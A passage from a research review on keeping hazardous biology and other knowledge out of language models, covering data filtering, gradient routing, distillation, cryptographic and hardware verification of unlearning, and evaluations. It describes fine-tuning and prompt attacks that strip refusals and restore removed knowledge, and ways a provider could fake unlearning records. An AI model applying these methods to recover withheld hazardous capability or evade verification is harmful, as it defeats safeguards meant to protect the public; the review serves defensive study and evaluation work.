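| Test | Questions without known shortcuts, and answers rated separately | 255 other questions from the benchmark |
| Score before the attack | About 35% and 24% | 40.8% |
| Result | Resisted for nearly 10,000 steps | Passed 60% after about 126 steps |

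The model trained on about 756 questions in 126 steps, less than one pass through the 1,020 available. It can't have learned much virology from them. It probably learned what correct answers in this benchmark look like, along with facts that several questions share. The unedited Llama model needed only ten steps at this rate, and 60 questions seem too few to teach a model that much biology.

The 60% threshold is also higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored on the whole benchmark. The attack that pushed the filtered model past 60% therefore did something other than restore the knowledge the filter had withheld.

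The result is still evidence against relying on the filter to keep the benchmark score low, and it shows that the attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's data. A developer who tested the model by fine-tuning it only on papers would have missed this attack. The learning rate also mattered. At 10⁻⁵, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while all nine edited models without SpecDef passed 60% within about 70 steps.

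Some of that resistance may not come from filtering. The edited models were versions of Llama, while O'Brien and colleagues' models are weaker and have a different design. According to Rosati and colleagues, even the unfiltered one learns nothing when the learning rate is below 10⁻⁵. The obvious control is to run the same attack on the unfiltered model and count its steps to 60%, but Rosati and colleagues' results table has no row for it.

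### Filtering words instead of documents

If an article on farming contains one paragraph about a pathogen, a document filter must either delete the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

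They first needed labels for single tokens. They used an existing tool to break the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B into thousands of features, then picked out 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only one word is obviously medical. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that used little enough compute to run on the whole training set.

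Rathi and Radford tried two ways to filter the flagged tokens. In masking, the model still reads them but never learns to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them, so the model doesn't see them at all. Removal breaks up sentences but keeps out more of the subject.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, meaning that the filtered model predicted this text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

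An attacker doesn't need 7,000 times as much compute, however. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Compared with a model edited with RMU, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens, the one trained with masking 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering 1.5 times as many. The slowdown measures how little medical knowledge a model has at release, but the compute needed for an attack depends on how fast the model learns afterwards. A model already trained on English and biology learns medicine much faster than an untrained one.

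When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. The remedy was to delete more data. A poor classifier set to flag anything remotely medical still removed most of the medical material, and larger models could learn the other subjects from what was left, though somewhat less well.

A model may need to recognise a dangerous subject in order to refuse it, so removing the subject from the training data might also have made the models harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models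 trained on token-filtered text could still tell medical text from other text, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably train such a model to refuse a removed subject as a whole, but not to refuse only parts of it.

### Gradient routing with a removable part

Filtering misses any hazardous document that nobody labeled. Gradient routing is meant to reduce this problem. The developer trains the model on all the documents, steers the hazardous knowledge into one part of the network, and then deletes that part.

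Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training data into three groups:

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network, but changes only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
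- Unlabelled text passes through the whole network and changes all of it.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text also tends to end up in the reserved part. Once that part has learned some of the subject from labelled examples, it contributes most to the model's predictions on similar text, so training on that text mostly changes that part. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

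A more realistic test used SGTM to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. Fine-tuning the model until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million for a model edited with RMU. A model trained without any biology articles needed 85 million. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles also needed 92 million, but it had lost much more knowledge of the last three fields than the SGTM model.

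The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply about two thirds as much text as it took to teach the subject the first time. With RMU, the attacker needed much less. The gap between document filtering and RMU is about 6.5-fold here, compared with 1.5-fold in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they found that the gap grows with size and their model was larger. The difference might come from the subject, the RMU settings or the mix of fine-tuning text.

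SGTM needs about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept because the models were far too small for a meaningful evaluation on WMDP.

### One model with several removable subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each subject to every layer. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, or delete it before releasing the weights.

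Researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced models with and without each subject. Filtering the training data would have taken five runs, one for each combination tested. Several modules also worked together without interfering with each other, although the model had never trained with all of them active.

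Roland and colleagues measure how much of a subject remains in a model by finding how far into training an ordinary model reaches the same error. A score of 1 means none of the subject is missing. With complete labels, GRAM came close to filtering, which they treat as the gold standard. When they hid half of the labels, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The filtered model had learned the subjects from the unlabelled half, while GRAM had moved much of that learning into its modules.

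A score of 0.60 is still high. It means that the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Some of that ability comes from knowing general English and scientific style, which any model picks up. The score doesn't measure how much of the rest comes from knowing virology.

With complete labels, scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's scores stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The largest sizes had only one run each. Fine-tuning also became less effective at restoring the removed knowledge as the models grew, but the attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject at every size, so the attack shrank relative to the original training. Shilov and colleagues gave their attacker up to 92 million tokens for a much smaller model. Roland and colleagues say that an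 attacker with much more data or computing power should be able to recover part of the ability.

### Why gradient routing isn't exact deletion

Unlike SISA's separate models, the weights that remain in SGTM and GRAM can depend on the hazardous text.

In GRAM, a batch of labelled virology text always changes the virology module, and with a set probability it also changes the shared weights, which everyone gets. Roland and colleagues set that probability to one half in the experiment with real subjects, because the module works better if the shared weights have had some training on its subject.

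SGTM blocks that route for labelled text, but two others remain. Unlabelled hazardous text can change any weight. Even with perfect labels, the reserved part is active whenever the model trains on unlabelled harmless text. What that part has learned therefore affects the model's errors on that text, and so the changes to every other weight. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the text outside biology was in the unlabelled group. The effect on any one weight is probably tiny, but neither method has a proof that its result matches retraining, or a limit on how much the two can differ.

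### Copying an edited model into a fresh network

Developers have to set up filtering and gradient routing before training starts. Lee and colleagues looked for a way to get similar resistance from a model that has already learned the subject. They had earlier found that a new network can copy a model's outputs without copying its hidden knowledge of Korean, which suggested a method. The developer edits the model to suppress the subject, then uses distillation, which means training a randomly initialised network to imitate the edited model.

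The experiments removed Korean from a bilingual model, and multiplication and division from a model that also knew addition and subtraction. Copies trained to reproduce the edited models' answers relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the edited models themselves, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The text used to train a copy needs no labels and can even include the unwanted text, because the copy learns the edited model's answers to it and not the text itself. The developer needs labelled examples only for the first edit, and in these experiments they came to about 0.01% of the training data.

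The quality of the copy depends on how well the original model was edited. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the removed ones. Another edit, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subject, left it with 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was clearly less resistant to relearning than the copy of the other model.

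Training a new network costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited model instead of replacing it, then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α) × θ_edited + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets the extent of the damage. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 with β = 1 the result is a fresh network. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation.

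Those results come from small models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's subjects but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88%, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as Google's original training. A developer could run a longer repair, but for the largest models, 60% of the original computation is a very large amount to use for removing one subject.

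Distillation also loses the main advantage of filtering, which is knowing where the model's knowledge came from. The edited model has learned the subject, and any of that knowledge that still appears in its outputs can pass to the copy. The evidence that little passes comes from relearning attacks, so it has the same limits as those attacks.

### Evo 2 and public virus data

Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, predicts and generates DNA sequences much as a language model does text. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, which include plants, animals and people. These viruses were unusually easy to identify because genome databases record what each sequence is and usually what the virus infects. Developers of language models have no comparable labels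 for web pages.

The attacker has the same advantage, since many of the missing genomes are public. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The fine-tuned model predicted the sequences of other human viruses better than both the original model and a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. It was also better than chance, though only slightly, at picking out mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade the immune system, even though it had never been trained on that virus. Given one such mutation and one other, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

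Maiwald and colleagues' work on protein models supports the same conclusion, since recovering the missing performance cost about $80. O'Brien and colleagues hope that data will be the attacker's bottleneck. This seems reasonable for laboratory know-how scattered over thousands of papers, but it doesn't hold for viral genomes that anyone can download. These experiments measured prediction, though, and a model that predicts viral sequences well may still be unable to design a working virus.

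### How close filtering comes to a guarantee

Filtering is arguably the nearest thing to a guarantee because it relies on provenance, a reliable record of what went into the model. If a document was never in the training data, the model holds nothing from it. This is true of a network of any size, requires no noise or assumptions about curvature, and cannot be changed by a fine-tuning attack. None of the edits to finished language models offers anything similar.

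Knowing which documents a model was trained on does not establish what it can do, and a filter removes only the hazardous documents it recognises. A filter with 98.2% recall would leave 18,000 of every million hazardous documents in the training data.

The effect of hazardous documents that slip past a filter is unclear for very large models. Filtering became more effective as models grew in the experiments of Rathi and Radford and of Roland and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that remain. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, in which the number needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of ordinary hazardous documents, larger models need more accurate filters. The largest filtered language model in these experiments has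 6.9 billion weights, too few to settle the question.

Filtering can also miss relevant text when the labels are correct, because a model may learn an ability from documents about something else. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. A filter that removed French documents would have kept those pages.

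The other methods in these experiments are mostly meant to approximate filtering with fewer resources or fewer labels, and at best they match it when the labels are good. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed more knowledge of the unwanted subjects than filtering did, even though it had trained on all of the hazardous text. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a developer who trusts the labels. If the developer doesn't trust them, gradient routing may produce a model that knows less about the hazardous subjects, but the developer can no longer say that the model was never trained on the listed documents.

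## Checking the procedure: records, cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A developer who filters the training data knows what went into the model, but a regulator has only the developer's word for it. Here the developer is the provider, which claims to have removed something, and the regulator is the verifier, which checks the claim. A provider may be tempted to cheat because retraining costs money and the removed data may have improved the model.

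Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another, and that a provider can choose which result to publish. Besides testing the finished model, a verifier can check how the provider made it.

### Weights and training logs

A verifier can't confirm from a model's weights alone that a record was left out of training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on different data can lead to practically the same weights. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training numbers ends up at 5 whether it trains on 4 and 6 or on 3 and 7, so nobody who sees the 5 can tell whether the data included the 4. If a provider's weights match those of a model retrained without the record, the verifier learns only that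 the provider could have produced them without it.

Certificates have the same problem, because a single set of weights doesn't show which procedure produced it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a certificate needs a separate check that the provider ran the certified algorithm.

A training log looks more promising, but Thudi and colleagues found that a log can pass verification even if the provider trained on the record it claims to have removed. The log lists the model's checkpoints, the data used at each step and the settings, so a verifier can repeat the steps and see whether each one leads to the next checkpoint. Researchers designed these logs to settle who owns a model, and they assumed a thief wouldn't have the log. With unlearning, the party who might cheat is the owner, who has the whole log and a reason to alter it.

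In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) confirmed on image classifiers that replaying a log can mislead a verifier. In one experiment, the model with faked unlearning still scored 100 on the CIFAR-10 photographs it was supposed to have forgotten, compared with 83.6 for a model that was actually retrained without them. The replayed steps mostly differed from the log by less than 0.001.

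A verifier would probably not accept differences of that size. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these normal differences and found that the known ways of falsifying a log often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who bases the tolerance on measured rounding differences should therefore catch these falsified logs.

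Zhang and colleagues also produced a misleading log that leaves no error, but a dishonest provider would gain little from it. Producing it took as much computing as honest retraining, and in the standard setting the resulting model scored less than two points higher on the deleted images than an honestly retrained one.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, add a theorem that randomly drawn data is extremely unlikely to be a valid substitute for a given record. Web text contains many copies, so it isn't random in this sense. If a website reprints the review from the toxin example, an accurate log could show that the provider left out the original, even though training on the reprint had the same effect.

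### A cryptographic proof of unlearning

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) replaces the log with a cryptographic proof that the provider ran an agreed procedure. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the data or the model.

The provider begins by publishing hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string. The provider hashes every training record and links the hashes in a chain, so the last one depends on all the others. It publishes one hash each for the training records, the deleted records, the model's weights and the internal state of the training program. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because if the provider later changes a record or a weight, the data will no longer match the published hash.

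Next, the provider proves that the committed model comes from running the agreed program on the committed data. It uses a SNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. To build one, the provider rewrites the whole training run as a list of simple equations. For a model with a single weight w, one training step on a record with input x and label y becomes

w·x = a

(a − y)·x = g

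w′ = w − ηg

where η is the learning rate and w′ is the new weight. The SNARK shows that the provider knows numbers that satisfy every equation and match the published hashes, without revealing those numbers. If the provider had computed even one step wrongly, its chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts would be negligible.

When someone requests a deletion, the provider moves the record's hash from the training list to the deleted list and updates the model. It then proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure, that the two lists share no records, and that no record has been removed from the deleted list. The person who made the request also gets a proof that their record is on the deleted list. Since the lists don't overlap, the record can't be in the training data.

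Every later update needs a proof too, or the provider could delete a record and then put it back. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a provider can't do this undetected as long as the hash function and the SNARK are secure.

Tests of the scheme ran on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory. For linear regression on 100 records with ten features each, proving three passes of training took 4 minutes 32 seconds, and checking the proof took 1 minute 36 seconds. A neural network with four hidden neurons needed 24 minutes 16 seconds. The largest real dataset had 554 records with six features each, and a proof for linear regression on it took 13 minutes 36 seconds. Another version of the proof system cuts checking to one second, but the proof for the 100 records then takes about 34 minutes.

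A valid proof shows that the provider ran a particular procedure, so its usefulness depends on how well that procedure removes the knowledge. Proving the removal of ten records took 4 minutes 58 seconds for retraining and 53 seconds for gradient ascent, but gradient ascent often leaves the knowledge recoverable.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also leave two gaps. Their scheme gives every record its own identifier, so a provider could add a deleted document again under a new identifier. The proof doesn't show that the provider answers users with the same model that the proof covers. For an open model, the second gap is easy to close, since anyone can hash the downloaded weights and compare the result with the published hash.

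### Hidden deletions and random batches

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, keep the committed data fixed and give each record a secret bit, bᵢ, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if the provider must delete it. Training then uses the gradient

(1/Σbᵢ) × Σ bᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i. A record with a bit of 0 contributes nothing. The provider proves that it used the committed bits, and in each new round it may turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. Outsiders can't see which records it deleted, or how many. For a small neural network, adding the bits made the list of equations only 0.17% longer.

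The scheme also uses a random function to pick the records for each step, so the provider cannot choose them. Anyone can check the function's output. This makes it much harder for the provider to steer the retrained model back toward the old one.

Near-copies of a deleted record remain a problem. Wang and colleagues have the provider prove how closely each record's effect on the model resembles that of the deleted record, which exposes the near-copies. They leave open what to do with them, partly because a near-copy may belong to someone else who wants it kept. This dispute should be rare with hazardous documents, because a developer who deletes one wants every copy gone.

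### Secure hardware

*Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) relies on a processor instead of a mathematical proof. Some Intel processors can set aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that the rest of the computer can't alter, even if its owner tries. In a step called attestation, the processor signs a statement of which program ran in the enclave and what it produced. A verifier can check the signature through a service that Intel runs.

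In this design the enclave trains a model with SISA. Enclaves on the processors common at the time had only about 94 megabytes for programs, so the training records and checkpoints stay in ordinary storage. The enclave itself keeps about three megabytes of data for checking that nobody has altered what it loads. It also ties every checkpoint to a fresh random number, so the provider can't substitute an old checkpoint that was trained on the deleted record.

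To delete a record, the enclave removes it from its list, retrains the model using SISA and signs the result. It can also sign each answer to a user together with the hash of the model that produced it, which closes the gap left by Eisenhofer and colleagues. A second enclave can monitor the answers for users.

Weng and colleagues trained a two-layer network on one of five data shards, which held 56,073 shopping records. The network reached 95.14% accuracy, and deleting a single record made no clear difference. This method can handle much larger models than the cryptographic one because the enclave runs the training program directly.

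The verifier has to trust more in return. Intel must have built the processor properly and kept its signing keys safe, and the programs in the enclave must have no bugs. Weng and colleagues exclude attacks that extract secret keys from the chip by observing how it behaves, though other researchers have carried out such attacks on these enclaves. This exclusion is serious when the provider is the suspect, because the provider has physical access to the machine and could sign anything with a stolen key.

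Attestations and SNARKs also don't show that the provider has erased every copy of the original weights, which someone could still steal.

### How far the demonstrations are from a language model

The number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples gives a rough measure of the size of a training run. The table uses this measure to compare the largest networks in these experiments with VaultGemma, a Google language model trained with differential privacy, counting each of VaultGemma's training tokens as one example.

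| Training run | Weights | Examples processed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 50 (one step) | Cryptographic proof in 0.94 seconds |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | 49 | 300 | Cryptographic proof in 24 minutes |
| Weng and colleagues | About 77,000 | About 1.2 million | Attestation by an enclave |
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | About 53 trillion | None of this kind |

By this measure, VaultGemma's training was more than 500 billion times as large as the run in the enclave and about 3.6 billion billion times as large as the run that Eisenhofer and colleagues proved. VaultGemma is small compared with the leading models of 2026.

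More is possible today than the experiments in the table show. Wang and colleagues cite work from 2024 on proving the training of deep neural networks, and Weng and colleagues hope to extend their method to specialised processors that train models much faster. But the time and memory needed for a cryptographic proof are a real obstacle. The linear regression needed 300 small updates, which an ordinary processor can do in under a millisecond, so the proof took more than 200,000 times as long as the training. At that ratio, a proof for one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, would need more than 3 billion processor-hours. Weng and colleagues also mention a proof system that used 86 gigabytes of memory to prove one multiplication of two 512-by-512 tables of numbers, and a language model multiplies larger tables throughout its training.

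Checking only some of the training steps takes less computation. Weng and colleagues describe an earlier system in which fast, unprotected processors do the training and an enclave repeats a random selection of steps. If the enclave repeated 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run, a provider who secretly used a single forbidden document in only four steps would escape detection about 96% of the time. A provider who used forbidden documents in 1,000 steps would escape about once in 25,000 times. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching the use of a whole subject than of a single record, unless the provider packs the forbidden documents into a few very large batches.

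Later deletions from a model with separable parts could also take little computation to verify. A provider would first have to prove which data trained each of FlexOlmo's experts, but it could then delete an expert and use hashes to show that the remaining parts hadn't changed.

### From listed records to a subject

All these schemes start with a list of records, but a regulator concerned about weapons would want a proof about a subject. The bits that Wang and colleagues use may offer a way to get one.

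Suppose the developer commits to every document it has collected. The regulator then publishes a classifier f, which scores how likely a document is to concern biological weapons, and a threshold τ. For each document xᵢ, the developer proves that it ran the classifier correctly and set

bᵢ = 1 if f(xᵢ) < τ, and bᵢ = 0 otherwise

It then proves that training started from random weights and used only the documents with a bit of 1. Finally, the regulator checks that the hash of the released weights matches the one in the proof. The regulator now knows that every document used to train the model scored below the threshold.

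The developer has to commit to the data before seeing the classifier. Otherwise they could reword valuable documents until they scored just below the threshold.

For hazardous knowledge, this would have several advantages over a list. The classifier scores every copy separately, so it could catch the reprinted review and perhaps the forum post that repeats the temperature in different words. The developer also wouldn't have to reveal which documents it removed, which matters because a list of the most dangerous documents on the web would help attackers. If a better classifier appeared later, the developer could run it over the same committed data and prove how many of the documents it had used would now count as hazardous.

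Proving the filtering should be much easier than proving the training, because filtering takes much less computation and a developer can score documents independently and in parallel. But a proof of filtering alone would leave the developer free to train on other data. One compromise would be to prove the filtering cryptographically and have secure hardware attest the training.

Even the complete proof would not show that the classifier scores documents correctly. It would be valid even if the classifier gave every document a score of zero. If a hazardous document scored below the threshold, the developer could train the model on it with the regulator's approval. The regulator would therefore have to test the classifier separately, on the kinds of web pages and papers that the developer uses.

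Undisclosed data is harder to deal with. If the proof covers every step from random weights to the released model, documents outside the commitment can't have changed the weights directly. They may still have had an indirect effect, for example if the committed data include text written by another model that was trained on those documents. If the proof covers only the last stage of training, the starting weights could already reflect any undisclosed data.

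Even if the classifier makes no mistakes and the developer hides nothing, the proof covers only the training documents, not the hazardous facts or skills the model infers from harmless ones.

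## Checking the model: membership tests, internal comparisons and attempts to restore the ability

A proof that the removal procedure was followed doesn't show what the finished model can do, so a verifier also has to test the model. How useful the test is depends on how much access the provider allows.

### Membership inference

The usual check on a deletion is membership inference, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so a simple attack flags every record whose error falls below a threshold. More elaborate attacks use shadow models, which the tester trains on known data to compare how a model behaves on records inside and outside its training set. If the attack flags the removed records before the deletion but not afterwards, the deletion seems to have worked.

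Raw results are hard to interpret because these attacks also make mistakes about retrained models. Tu and colleagues ran them on image classifiers after several kinds of unlearning. In one group of models, four approximate methods scored slightly better than full retraining, even though no method can remove a record more completely than retraining does.

Their alternative is a game. A referee randomly divides a dataset into records to keep, records to remove, and an equal number of records that the developer never uses. The developer trains a model on everything except the unused records, then unlearns the ones to remove. A player gets the resulting model and some records, which all come either from the removed group or from the unused group, and has to say which. The player's advantage is

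Adv = |Pr[says "removed" | removed records] − Pr[says "removed" | unused records]|

where each probability is an average over every possible division of the data. The unlearning method's score is 1 minus the advantage of the best player.

The averaging guarantees that retraining gets a perfect score. Suppose an attack flags every blurry photograph as removed. If most of the blurry photographs are in the removed group, the attack looks successful. If the referee swaps the removed and unused groups, the attack fails by the same amount. A retrained model has seen neither group, so the swap doesn't change it and the two results cancel. Trying every division would take far too much computing, so Tu and colleagues use one division and its swap. They prove that two unrelated random divisions don't give the same guarantee, because some attack could then get the maximum advantage even against a retrained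 model.

Certified removal limits the advantage of every player:

Adv ≤ 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1))

With a negligible δ, the limit is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.49 at ε = 0.5. It reaches 1 at an ε of about 1.1, and the theorem guarantees nothing from that point on. Tu and colleagues checked the theorem on classifiers trained with differential privacy at ε between 50 and 600. The scores fell as ε rose, as expected, but all of these values are outside the range where the guarantee holds.

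A good score can also mean that the attacks were weak. An ordinary classifier with nothing removed scored 0.587, compared with 0.993 for a retrained one. A verifier therefore also needs to score the original model, to see how large a gap the attacks can produce between its score and a retrained model's.

For hazardous knowledge, the bigger problem is that the game only tests whether records were removed, so a retrained model scores perfectly even if it learned the same facts from other documents. A model edited with RMU might also score well even though its knowledge can be recovered, because its output on removed and unused papers about toxins may look equally garbled to the player. Conversely, a model could score badly because it recognises the opening of a removed paper, even if it can't explain anything in the paper.

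### Comparing a model's internals before and after

A check that uses only a model's outputs can also fail because the provider controls those outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested three such checks on image classifiers: accuracy on the removed images, membership inference, and a comparison of predicted probabilities before and after removal. They submitted classifiers with misleading outputs and unchanged internal representations. Of these, 97.0% passed the checks when the request was to remove a whole category, and 97.7% when it was to remove individual images.

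Zhou and colleagues then built a check that looks inside the model. The verifier runs the original and the submitted model on the removed images and on an equal number of retained ones, and measures four things for each image:

- whether different units in the network respond most strongly,
- how far the image's representation has moved,
- whether its nearest neighbours among other images have changed,
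- how well it still fits with images of its own category.

Any further training moves representations a little, so the verifier looks for changes that are larger on the removed images than on the retained ones. The verifier shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The verifier accepts the submission if at least two of the four measures show a larger gap than chance would be likely to produce.

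It accepted 98.9% of genuine category deletions and 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual images, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It also rejected most models that had only trained further on the images they were supposed to forget. The verifier doesn't need the weights or the training log, but does need the original model, and has to trust that the reported representations come from the submitted model.

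"Genuine" here means that the provider ran an unlearning method, and four of the six methods were approximate edits. The check therefore confirms that someone made a targeted change, but not that the knowledge is gone. It also often accepts incomplete deletions. When Zhou and colleagues removed only three quarters of the requested images, 84.2% of the category deletions and 64.7% of the others still passed. A provider who left a quarter of the documents about a weapon in the training data would be far from removing the subject.

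Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models and other generative models to later work. The results may not carry over to language models, because one edited with RMU would probably pass the check. RMU produces the pattern the check tests for without removing most of the knowledge.

TRIAGE, the closest equivalent for language models, can't prove removal either, and the results Ataee and Triantafillou report depend heavily on the choice of measure. The three methods they class as having no real effect on Llama-3.1-8B changed sensitivity to the forget set by less than 0.1%, but changed the curvature measure by about 22%. Much of that 22% may be noise in the estimate, but a verifier who looked only at curvature could mistake the change for a substantial edit.

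### What each level of access adds

Membership tests and internal comparisons don't settle whether a dangerous ability remains, so a verifier has to try to restore it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a tester finds with each additional kind of access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-weight Llama model, saved versions at different strengths of removal, and attacked 65 models in 11 ways.

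Five attacks used only prompts. They searched for a single piece of text that would raise the score across all questions, so they couldn't succeed by forcing the correct answer letter on one question at a time. Two attacks altered the model's activations while it was running, which requires access to its internals. The other four changed the weights by deleting some or by fine-tuning.

The table gives scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions for the original model and the best version from each of five methods. The last column gives a rating out of 10 for the model's written answers before any attack.

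| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A verifier who could only send prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had worked almost perfectly, but one who could also fine-tune the model would have recovered nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. TAR resisted fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that few people would want to use it.

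Fine-tuning was also quick. No run took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The best attack on activations or weights raised the original model's score by only one point, which suggests that the edited models were mostly recovering what they already knew rather than learning from the biology papers used as training text.

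Letting evaluators fine-tune a model is useful even if the public will only be able to prompt it. Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of one Llama model, and the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that the other researchers hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. A model that resists fine-tuning is therefore likely to resist prompts that nobody has thought of yet, although five exceptions in 65 is too many for a guarantee. Models other than this Llama model may also behave differently.

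Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the 11 attacks' success, so a verifier with limited time gains more from trying different kinds of attack than from trying many variants of one.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and more than a million dollars' worth of processor time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to stop the larger version of gpt-oss from refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

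Further training almost eliminated refusals without lowering the model's general ability. It also raised many biology scores substantially, partly because the model now rarely refused. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing.

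Training on 264 hacking exercises made little difference to cybersecurity performance. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, which a little more cybersecurity training wouldn't fix.

OpenAI rated o3 below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The attack was much stronger than any of the academic attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that their training dataset was small and that they didn't try adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out before training. An attacker who collected similar documents might have done better. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what those models could do after fine-tuning.

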